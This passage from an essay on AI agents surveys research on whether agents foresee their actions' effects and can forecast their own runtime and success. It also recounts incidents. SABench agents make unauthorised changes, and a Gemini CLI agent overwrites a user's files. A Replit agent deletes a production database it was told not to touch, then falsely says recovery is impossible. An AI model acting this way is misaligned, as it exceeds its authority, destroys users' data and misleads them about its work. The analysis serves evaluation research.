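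Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can't recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it always makes the best choice. So an agent that restarts a server correctly on request may be acting out of habit, without knowing what the restart is likely to do.

The theorem gives some support to the sceptic's third premise, that a dangerous agent must know what its own acts do. It also makes the second premise harder to defend once an agent has shown broad competence over many steps, because it concerns the effects of that agent's own actions in that environment. But it doesn't show where the agent's knowledge came from, so it leaves open whether reading would have been enough.

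Real agents also don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. An agent at a command line, for example, sees only a small part of the machine it works on. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that don't see everything. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate world models from agents that fell well short of the required competence, so the assumptions may be stricter than necessary.

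### Whether agents look ahead before they act

The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that an agent will stop and work out what an unusual command would do before running it. To study this, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents a simulator that exactly copied their environment. At any step, an agent could try an action in the simulator and see the result before deciding what to do in the real environment. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling through, pushing boxes to their places, and moving objects with a robot arm.

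With the simulator, six of nine models had a lower average success rate, one stayed the same, and two gained one or two percentage points. GPT-5 used the simulator at least once in 21% of the tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on every task.

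Most of the trouble came from how the agents used the results. They repeated the same simulation, kept revising their plans without acting on them, or misread what they saw. One exception was the frozen lake, where GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89%, probably because a single simulated step shows whether the ice will hold.

The experiment may underestimate the value of foresight. In the published procedure, simulated steps count towards the total step limit, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer steps left for real actions. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, and none of the models had been trained to use a simulator. Still, the results show that access to correct predictions doesn't guarantee better actions.

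Newer models can have a similar problem with facts they could easily check. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent has to establish that the charge is a duplicate and that the customer is eligible. In tasks that required a single action, agents that acted did so before establishing all the necessary facts in 37% to 67% of cases, depending on the combination. When the agents established the facts first, nine of the ten combinations carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time.

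For three of the combinations, the researchers also turned the same tasks into questions about whether a proposed action should go ahead. These agents answered at least 95% of the questions correctly, but completed at most 52% of the tasks when they had to investigate and act themselves. An evaluator who only asks a model about a proposed restart could therefore greatly overestimate how carefully it will act when it has the restart tool.

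### Side effects of completed tasks

An agent can also do what the user asked and change something else along the way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For every task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared this list with the changes the agent made. For example, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. The agent replies, but also adds a comment to the company's internal ticket about the same outage.

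Of 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came from deliberately ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. Agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. Without the ambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change.

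Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 achieved the goal in 88.1% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 achieved it in 87.6% and made such changes in 23.9%. A test that measured only task completion would score them about equally.

SABench doesn't directly measure whether an agent can predict what its calls will change. An agent that adds a comment to a ticket probably knows that the comment will appear there and thinks it is being helpful. To test prediction, an evaluator could ask the agent to list everything a call will change before making it. Any change missing from the list is an error of prediction. If the agent lists an unauthorised change and makes the call anyway, that is an error of judgement, which a better world model wouldn't prevent.

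### When looking has consequences

Checking the state of a system before changing it is usually safe, but sometimes the check itself takes away an option. Suppose a colleague sends an agent a password through a link that works only once. If the agent opens the link just to see whether it works, it may not be able to get the password later.

Zhang (2026) studied this in *Seen Is Set in Stone* with stories about time travel. In one, a dance can take place only if a golden dragon head was on the troupe's van and the troupe goes to the right gate. The agent can read some records, then travel back once and put the head on the van. Under one version of the rules, whatever the agent has read must stay true. A notice names the right gate, so the agent should read it. There is a 70% chance that the head was left behind in the hall, and a photo shows whether it was. If the agent looks at the photo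 and sees the head there, it can no longer change that. The dance is certain to take place if the agent reads only the notice and then loads the head, but looking at the photo first reduces the chance to 30%.

Each model played 30 such stories 12 times. The table shows how often it read the harmful record.

| Model | Reading is harmless | Reading fixes the past | With a reminder under every record |
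|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 1% |

Sonnet read the record more often when doing so could ruin its plan. It won 67% of the games, while the best strategy would have won 91%. DeepSeek Flash did much better and read the harmful record only 4% of the time. The three models in the table understood the rule. After reading a record that blocked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted that change, and Sonnet usually said that its attempt would fail.

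The reminder was only that reading this record could make some changes impossible. It also appeared under harmless records, so it didn't reveal the answer. The models could evidently work out the consequence, but often didn't unless something prompted them at that point. Because the stories are artificial and the agents had to reason from an unfamiliar rule, they had little help from accounts of what happened to other people. The experiment therefore tests whether they think through the effects of their own actions.

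### How an unchecked command destroyed a folder of files

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, he asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and reasonably suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there.

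The agent's command to create the folder failed, but the agent acted as if the folder existed and ran a series of commands to move the files into it. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records that these moves overwrote all but one of the files and that attempts to reverse them failed.

The way move commands commonly work explains the loss. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it. If nothing of that name exists, the command treats the name as a new name for the file. With made-up file names, the sequence looks like this:

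1. The agent tries to create a folder called "archive", and this fails.
2. It moves "plan.txt" to "archive". There is no such folder, so "plan.txt" becomes a file called "archive".
3. It moves "budget.txt" to "archive". This file also takes the name "archive" and replaces the first one.
4. Every further move replaces the file before it, until only the last one is left.

Each move can finish without an error even if the new folder doesn't exist, so the absence of errors was no evidence that the plan was working. Listing the parent folder after the first step would have shown that the new folder was missing.

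*I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files* is Gupta's own account, published under the username anuraag2601. In a passage that a reader quoted, the agent says that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and that it misinterpreted the moves as successful. It also says that the moves sent the files "to an unknown location". If the moves overwrote the files, as the database records, this was also wrong, because all but one of them no longer existed. In that case, the agent was still wrong about what its commands had done after it had reported that something had gone wrong.

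We can't tell from this incident whether the agent knew what a move command does when the destination folder is missing. An evaluator could ask the model that separately. If it answers correctly, the accident came from a wrong belief that the folder existed. Records of other people's actions could encourage this belief, because people who move files into a new folder have usually succeeded in creating it. Those who saw an error stopped to deal with it. A model that treats its own move command as the same kind of evidence would assume the folder exists, which is the auto-suggestive delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. One incident isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

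### A database that the agent said was lost

The same month, an agent from the coding service Replit made the opposite mistake about whether its user could undo the damage. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that, according to Lemkin, the agent deleted his database although he had told it not to change any code without permission.

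When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, Replit told him that its rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, didn't cover databases, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. It also told him that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed all versions. He later added that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) instead says that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but agrees that the agent had told him a rollback wouldn't work.

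The agent could probably have found the correct information. The Stack quotes Replit's introductory documentation, which says that a rollback also discards "any database changes". The same passage says that the rollback affects the "development environment", whereas Lemkin had lost a production database, the one the live application uses. A reader could therefore have doubted that a rollback would help. That doubt was a reason to try the rollback or to say that it might not work, but the agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. If he had believed this, he might have given up on data that he could still recover.

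Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what options were available. Neither would be surprising in a model that had read many accounts of people permanently losing databases, because most of those people weren't using Replit's rollback. Replit's chief executive later said the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically, had improved its rollback system, and was working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. With the databases separated, a wrong prediction during development should no longer destroy live data, even if the agent's predictions are no better than before.

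## Testing whether the model can predict its own speed and success

An agent that knows exactly what a restart does may still misjudge how long it will take to perform one, or how likely it is to succeed. It may give the times and success rates it has read for people as its own. An evaluator can check for this fairly easily, because an agent's real times and success rates often differ widely from people's, and the evaluator needs only a clock and a set of tests to measure them.

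### Estimates on a human scale

Garikaparthi (2026, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*) asked models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed the models doing the tasks. The tasks ranged from writing a "hello world" program to writing a short story, and took between 1 and 90 seconds. On average, GPT-5's estimates were 7.0 times the real duration and GPT-4o's were 4.4 times. Both models often estimated minutes for work that took seconds.

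Two small models with public weights didn't make this error. Their typical estimates were somewhat too short and were unrelated to how long each task took. These models have also read about how long people take to do tasks, so copying those times can't by itself explain the whole pattern. But they ran on the researcher's own hardware, where a task can take much longer, so the same human-scale guess would look less excessive.

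Garikaparthi then asked the four models which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 pairs, the task labeled harder was the faster one. For example, writing FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables took 20.3. GPT-5 was right on only 2 of these 11 pairs, which suggests that it judged duration by how hard a task sounds. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time. But the other three models got five or six pairs right, and if all four were guessing, the chance that at least one would do as badly as GPT-5 is about one in eight. Several pairs were also nearly tied, including one at 8.3 and 8.4 seconds.

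GPT-5's time estimates looked more accurate when it reasoned for longer. Its median estimate was 7.8 times too long at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times too long at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes this to the extra reasoning slowing the work, which brings the actual time closer to the model's human-scale guess.

### Forecasts by agents at work

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (October 2026) ran a much larger test with three recent agents: Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's, Codex. Each agent forecast how long it would need for 222 tasks, including exam questions, software projects and AI research. In separate sessions, it did the tasks with no time limit.

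To separate a constant bias from a failure to respond to the task, the researchers fitted a line to the logarithms of the forecasts and runtimes:

log(forecast) = α + β log(runtime) + error

Suppose three tasks take an agent 5, 20 and 80 minutes. If it forecasts 15, 60 and 240 minutes, the slope β is 1, because the forecasts grow in proportion to the runtimes. Each forecast is three times too long, so an evaluator can correct them all by dividing by three. If the agent forecasts 20 minutes for every task, the slope is 0. Its errors cancel out on average, because one forecast is four times too long and another is four times too short, but no single correction would make the forecasts useful.

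| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Typical miss | Forecasts too long | Average bias | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6× | 63% | 1.3× | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8× | 83% | 3× | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9× | 66% | 1.4× | 1.12 |

The typical miss is the average factor by which a forecast was wrong in either direction. All three slopes are close to 1, so the agents forecast longer times for tasks that took longer. Sol's forecasts were consistently too long, and dividing them by three would remove much of the error. Fable and Astra had little overall bias, and most of their error came from forecasts that were far too long for some tasks and far too short for others.

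A model needs little self-knowledge to predict that an exam question will take less time than a research project. The slopes were much lower when the tasks were more alike. In an earlier study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents rebuild programs from compiled copies. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to forecast about an hour and a half whatever the program, and their slopes were 0.24 and 0.19, respectively. At a slope of 0.24, a task that takes 16 times as long gets a forecast only about twice as long.

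Opus nevertheless looked accurate in that study because its habitual guess happened to be close to its actual running time. Its forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs 85. GPT-5.5 made similar guesses, averaging 72 minutes, but its runs averaged only 17.5. These were older models, and they made each forecast at the start of the session in which they did the work, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for the 222 tasks.

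An agent can also work for a requested length of time without being able to predict how long a task will take. When the researchers asked Astra to work for a set period, its runtime typically differed from the requested time by a factor of only 1.18. Astra could check a clock as it worked, and in 14 of the 158 runs the researchers reviewed, it appeared to finish early and then wait.

### Whose time the model has in mind

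The most direct way to test whose figures a model uses is to change who the question is about. In 4,100 separate sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the human professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Swapping "complete" for "finish" changed the answers by only about 10%, so sensitivity to wording doesn't explain the whole difference.

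Both models predicted that they would rebuild LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, in a working day or less, and that a person would need about two years of full-time work. Fable forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person, while Sol forecast 240 minutes for itself and 250,000 for a person.

A model that gives a lower figure for its own work isn't simply repeating a human figure, but it may not be using knowledge of its own runs either. Both models expected to be only slightly faster than "a frontier AI agent", so they may have relied on a general idea of AI agents, as the models in Blandfort and Pawar's tests of self-description seemed to.

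Neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, but the predicted advantage grew to about tenfold on long ones. Human figures may therefore still influence a model's estimates for short tasks, which fits the overestimates that Garikaparthi found for work lasting seconds. The main exception was operating a desktop by mouse and keyboard, where both models predicted that a human expert would do better than an agent.

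People don't use tokens to do a task, so a model can't copy token figures from accounts of human work. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked agents to predict their token use before fixing real software bugs. All the models underestimated it, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. Some of this error is unavoidable, because an agent's most expensive run on a bug typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest.

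Bai and colleagues also compared the agents' token use with experts' estimates of how long each bug would take a developer, and found only a weak rank correlation of 0.32. On about 7% of the bugs that experts expected a developer to fix within 15 minutes, the agents used more tokens than on the average bug expected to take over an hour. An agent that relied on even an accurate estimate of a developer's time would therefore often misjudge how much work it had ahead.

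### Estimating the time afterwards

An agent that can't predict how long a task will take might still know afterward how long it took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents how long their own finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. When Sol could see the full session record, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues to the time from the record, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6.

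The agents had evidently been getting the time from the record. Some logs contained lines such as "Finished in 2.34s", and many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. Without these clues, Astra at first gave no number in 29 of 46 answers, and the researchers had to ask again for its best guess.

The cut-down record also left out the models' encrypted reasoning, so the missing timestamps may not explain the whole change. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from exam questions, where the record contains little more than the question and the answer. On the other tasks, the typical misses without time clues were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable, perhaps because the number of steps gives some idea of the time.

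### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts of success can be good in two ways. They can be well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the agent succeeds, and they can distinguish the tasks it will complete from the ones it won't. Suppose an agent gives each of ten server repairs a 50% chance of success, then completes five. Its forecasts are well calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which repairs to give it.

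Now suppose it gives 90% to each of the five repairs it will complete and 80% to each of the five it will fail. Its average forecast is 85% and its success rate is 50%, so it is overconfident by 35 percentage points. Yet its discrimination is perfect, because it gives every success a higher forecast than every failure. Someone who has seen these results could let the agent attempt only the repairs it rates above 85%, and in this example it would complete all of them.

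Researchers usually measure discrimination by picking one success and one failure at random and asking how often the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. This measure is called AUROC. For the overall quality of the probabilities they often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast p and the result y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

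AUROC = P(p_success > p_failure) + ½ P(p_success = p_failure)

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every repair | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% for successes, 80% for failures | 35 points | 1.0 | 0.325 |

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) explains that AUROC tests only the ranking, while the Brier score tests whether the probabilities match the results. The overconfident forecasts have the worse Brier score here but are far more useful for choosing repairs. An evaluator can correct constant overconfidence from outside but can't recover a ranking that the model doesn't have.

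### What experience of failure changes

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming problems. Every model was overconfident, but most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

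To give each model experience of failure, the researchers then offered it nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code. They chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The model could see the results of earlier contracts, and the researchers told it to learn from its failures.

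All the models still forecast a success rate above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions, and earned almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts a little but became much more selective, accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. From the start, it had some ability to predict which problems it could solve. That ability didn't improve, but the model had made little use of it while accepting almost every contract.

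Experience therefore mainly made this model more cautious. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made roughly rational decisions given their own forecasts, so their main problem was that the forecasts were too high. This matters for safety because an agent that knew in advance which steps would fail could avoid them, and in a cyberattack, for example, a failed step can lead to detection.

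In a third experiment, models fixed real software bugs and gave a new forecast after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models got to know each task. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering forecast no better than the others. In the first two experiments, the researchers had turned reasoning off because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its forecast.

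### Forecasts that follow the task more than the model

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder software tasks. For each agent, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code. In another version, the researchers told the copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

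| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All three models distinguished their successes from their failures slightly better before the work than after seeing the finished code, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Looking for bugs made the models less overconfident, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for working code as for broken code. An evaluator could get about the same result by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate. The other two models lowered theirs more for broken code, as they would if they had found real faults, but the sample is too small to be sure.

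*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights at command-line work. Each model read 100 command-line tasks, estimated its chance of completing each one, and then attempted each task 32 times. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22, and GLM-5.2 by 13.

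It would be easy to conclude that the stronger model knows itself better. But adding the overconfidence to the success rates shows that the average forecasts were much alike:

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | about 80% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | about 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | about 86% |

Much of GLM-5.2's advantage in calibration comes from being better at the tasks. All three models seem to estimate a capable agent's chance of success, which is most accurate for the strongest of them. On one task, both Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

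The forecasts aren't always so alike. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 forecast a 96% chance and succeeded 29 times. On a second, harder set of tasks, the average forecasts were also further apart, at about 63%, 56% and 77%, but the success rates differed much more, at 22%, 32% and 62%.

Frontier models are still overconfident on long tasks. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering problems that take hours, such as designing an aircraft, and tested the results on cases the agents couldn't see. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 54.6%. On average, models overestimated their scores on the hidden cases by 21 percentage points. They scored 18 points lower on those cases than on the ones they could test, so they may have been overconfident mostly because they trusted their own tests too much.

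Models aren't always overconfident, though. In the earlier study in which agents rebuilt programs, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Opus 5 usually rated its finished work more than 10 points too low. On the same programs, Sol sometimes rated its work above 90% when it scored below 50%.

### Where the errors come from

A model might misjudge itself because it copies figures for humans, because it lacks the facts it needs, or because it is overconfident in general. General overconfidence fits most of the results on success, but it can't explain the runtime forecasts, because an overconfident agent should underestimate its runtime and these agents mostly overestimated theirs. The forecasts of token use were too low, so general overcaution about effort doesn't explain the errors either, although that experiment used different models and tasks.

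People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, an error known as the planning fallacy. They still make this error after a lifetime of acting and seeing the results, so a bad runtime forecast doesn't prove that a model lacks experience of its own actions. Models also aren't clearly worse than people at predicting success. Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia and picture questions in which models predicted their own accuracy about as well as people did, or better.

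Copying could explain the human-scale estimates for very short tasks, but the answers about LuaJIT show that it isn't the whole explanation. Records of other people's work could also inflate forecasts of success, because people write up solutions more readily than failures. None of these experiments tests this.

Much of the remaining error in the runtime forecasts comes from facts the model lacks. Garikaparthi points out that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a fast chip and 20 on a home computer, and that the model has no access to its own speed. Runtime also depends on the harness and the company serving the model. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko moved Fable 5.1 to Codex and a different provider, its runs on the same requests typically took 1.7 times as long. Sol consistently overestimated its runtimes threefold, as one would expect if its forecasts assumed a slower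 speed than its real one. But serving speed has no obvious bearing on whether a repair works, so it can't explain the errors in the forecasts of success.

Telling a model about its speed may not be enough for it to predict its speed accurately. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off its estimate had been on one task, its average overestimate fell from a factor of 13.2 to 2.3. But the later tasks were different, so the feedback may not have caused the improvement. Individual estimates were also still two to four times too long.

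An evaluator could test whether an agent's runtime forecasts are wrong because it copies what it has read or because it lacks facts about itself by running it at two serving speeds and stating the speed in its instructions. For tasks where the agent spends nearly all its time writing, halving the speed should double the forecast. If the forecast hardly changes, the agent isn't using the speed even when told it. The evaluator could then show the agent a log of its own past runtimes on similar tasks and compare its new forecasts with the log's average. If the forecasts are no more accurate than the average, a scheduler should use the average.

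To test predictions of success, the evaluator could give a weak and a strong model the same tasks and check whether their forecasts differ as much as their results. If they don't, the forecasts reflect how hard the tasks are rather than how capable each model is. Developers can also train a model on the outcomes directly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) does this by having an agent state, at every step, its chance of eventually succeeding.

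## Testing whether a model can learn to experiment by reading about experiments

An agent that doesn't know how long a restart takes in its own harness can restart a practice server and time it. It can fill many other gaps in its knowledge by trying something and looking at the result, if it knows how to run a useful trial. Text may teach this skill well, because people who track down a fault often write up each change they made, what happened next and what they concluded, and language models have read many such accounts.

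Lampinen and colleagues studied whether a model could learn to experiment from records alone. They compared such a model to a person who has only read about past experiments in a textbook and must then run new ones and use the results.

### Copying how an expert finds things out

Imagine a series of machines with five dials each. Turning one dial may move others, and the connections differ from machine to machine. An expert who meets a new machine turns every dial once and watches the rest. He then uses what he has seen to push one particular dial as high as it will go. A learner watches him do this on thousands of machines. In symbols, each recording looks like this:

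Experiments: do(X_1 = x_1), do(X_2 = x_2), …, do(X_n = x_n)

Use: do(the variable and value that the results favour for the goal)

The experiments are easy to copy because they are the same on every machine. Once the learner has run them on a new machine, it has the same information the expert would have, so in principle it could choose as well as he would. In practice, it has to run the same experiments even on machines unlike those it has watched, and respond to its own results instead of repeating the choices it saw.

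The expert in the prize-and-frog game already knew where the prize was when the recording began, so a model could copy his choice but not the knowledge behind it. The expert with the dials starts out ignorant, and the recording shows how he learns, so a model can also copy his way of learning.

Lampinen and colleagues also use the argument to answer Judea Pearl, who wrote in 2018 that a system trained only to fit data can't get beyond associations. They reply that the results in a scientific paper are still the results of interventions when someone else reads them.

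### A causal link that never occurred in training

To test the argument, Lampinen and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated systems with five variables, A to E. In every episode, they changed the connections between the variables, the strengths of those connections and the amount of noise. The agent first had five moves to experiment, each setting one variable to 4 or −4. The researchers then named a variable, and the agent had to raise it. During training, the network only learned to predict an expert's moves.

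The training data covered 1,277 patterns of connections, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. The two could still be correlated if a third variable affected both. In the tests, the strongest path to E went through D, and in the hardest version D was the best variable to change. An agent that had memorised which variables usually matter for E would have ignored D.

The agent earned close to the highest possible reward in both versions. Its choices also matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value of E.

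The researchers then removed the experiments from both training and testing, and the agent did much worse. Letting it watch the variables without changing them helped only a little. The agent could learn from the recordings how to look for a link, but it had to act to find out whether a particular link existed.

The variety of the recordings also mattered. The agent coped less well with the new link when it was trained on 428 patterns of connections instead of 1,277, and badly when it was trained on 195. A language model's training text is very varied, but it might contain only a few accounts of people investigating a given kind of tool.

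A second experiment had ten variables, only five of which mattered in any given episode. A signal marked those five, and the expert tested only them. The agent learned to do the same, even for combinations of variables it had never seen anyone test. It tested each relevant variable once and used the results well. The signal made this easier than most real investigations. An agent whose server won't start, for example, has to decide for itself which of several hundred settings are worth testing.

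Imitation doesn't always produce this skill. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kosoy and colleagues in which pure imitation did poorly on another task about causes. A Decision Transformer did somewhat better, but only when the researchers forced it to explore.

### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues next used a game with coloured, patterned shapes. In each episode, the agent earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one feature, which might be colour, shape or texture. The agent isn't given the relevant feature, but it can find out by using a magic wand that changes one feature of an object. If it turns one object into the only square and then earns a reward for picking it, the relevant feature is shape.

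During training, the game also gave explanations in words, for example that an object was correct because it was the only square. The agents learned to predict both these explanations and the expert's moves. Agents trained without the explanations had more trouble learning the game and did worse on new versions of it.

In another version, the rewarded object was always unique in all three features at once, so its selection couldn't show which feature mattered. When the researchers later separated the features, agents trained on explanations about shape chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. This is encouraging for a model that learns from text, because an explanation can supply information that the recorded actions don't. But the recordings fit each explanation equally well, so an agent trained on the wrong one would have followed it just as closely.

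To test a language model, the researchers put the game into words and gave it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example games in which, say, only colour or shape ever counted. Chinchilla then played a game in which texture counted. It could run the experiments and choose correctly by texture, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it was most reliable with both.

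The researchers gave Chinchilla a good deal of help. They let it pick from a list of possible moves and used the best of ten prompts, though they judged the prompts only on the features that appeared in the examples. The examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture. When the researchers used examples that stopped testing once they found the answer, Chinchilla did far worse at games about texture, perhaps because no example had shown anyone try texture or fail twice. The result shows that a model trained only on text can follow a demonstrated method to a conclusion that the examples don't contain, but it doesn't show whether the model would have thought of experimenting without a demonstration.

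Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their systems had a handful of variables and no feedback loops, and the agents had few experiments to choose from. They expect learners that also train by acting to be more robust, and they don't claim that hidden variables are no longer a problem. The experiments also carried no risk, whereas an agent that restarts a live server to see what happens can cut off customers.

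### A passive player that fails on its partner's data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learner can do badly with data that are demonstrably good enough. They trained pairs of agents on Atari video games. The active agent played the game and learned from the results. The passive agent never played during training, but learned from the same data in the same order. They call this setup a tandem.

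The two agents had the same design and differed only in their random starting values, yet the passive agent generally played much worse across 57 games. After 100 million training steps, the two disagreed about the best move in more than three quarters of situations, on average.

These agents don't imitate anyone. They estimate how many points each possible move will eventually bring, and usually make the move with the highest estimate. In simplified form, they update an estimate like this:

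Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of move a in situation s, r is the number of points the move earns immediately, and s′ is the situation that follows. The last term is the highest estimated value of any move available in s′, multiplied by γ, a number slightly below 1.

Suppose moving left is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 2. The active agent nearly always moves left, so the data contain hundreds of left moves and hardly any right ones. The passive agent has to guess the value of moving right from other situations, and guesses 11. When the researchers test it, it moves right and gets 2 points instead of 10. An active agent with the same wrong guess would also move right, but it would then see the result and correct the guess.

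Because each estimate depends on later estimates, an error can spread backwards from one situation to another. To test whether this was the main cause, the researchers had the passive agent use the active agent's estimates on the right-hand side of the update. The passive agent no longer overestimated its moves compared with the active agent, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games. The spread of errors therefore makes the problem worse but is not its main cause.

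Two other changes narrowed the gap more. One was having the active agent make more random moves, so that the data covered more of the alternatives. The other was having the passive agent share more of the active agent's network and train less of its own. When the passive agent trained only the last layer, it did as well as the active agent. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the passive agent does worse because a flexible network generalizes badly to cases that narrow data leaves out. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse.

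Different starting values might still have mattered, so the researchers also ran a "forked tandem". They trained one agent, copied it, and stopped training the original. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on those games. Although the copy started out exactly as good as the original, it deteriorated quickly in all but the easiest games.

When both agents played and the "passive" one learned from a mixture of their data, much of the gap closed if only 10% to 20% of the mixture came from its own play, and the gap disappeared if half did. More data from others can also help. Ostrovski and colleagues contrast their results with earlier successes by Agarwal and colleagues, whose passive agents learned from 200 million recorded steps, whereas the standard tandem setup kept only the latest million.

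### Why both results can hold

Lampinen and colleagues' agent copied the expert's choices, so it didn't have to estimate how bad the other options were. The passive Atari player had to rate every move and take the highest-rated one, so it tended to choose the moves it overrated most. Lampinen and colleagues also had unlimited new episodes in which the expert tried every relevant variable, while the Atari data came from an agent that mostly repeated what already worked.

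The agents also differed in how they could use the results of their actions during a test. The imitator ran its own experiments and kept the results in memory for its next choice, although its network didn't change. The Atari player had no comparable way to use the results of a bad move.

A language model's reading is more like imitating many different experts than like the Atari set-up. But written accounts have the same kind of gap, because administrators seldom report what would happen if they ran a command that everyone knows to avoid. A model that only continues such accounts may avoid the command too. If a developer or a harness instead has the model rate every possible command and run the highest-rated one, the model could overrate the avoided command and run it.

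### Kittens and children

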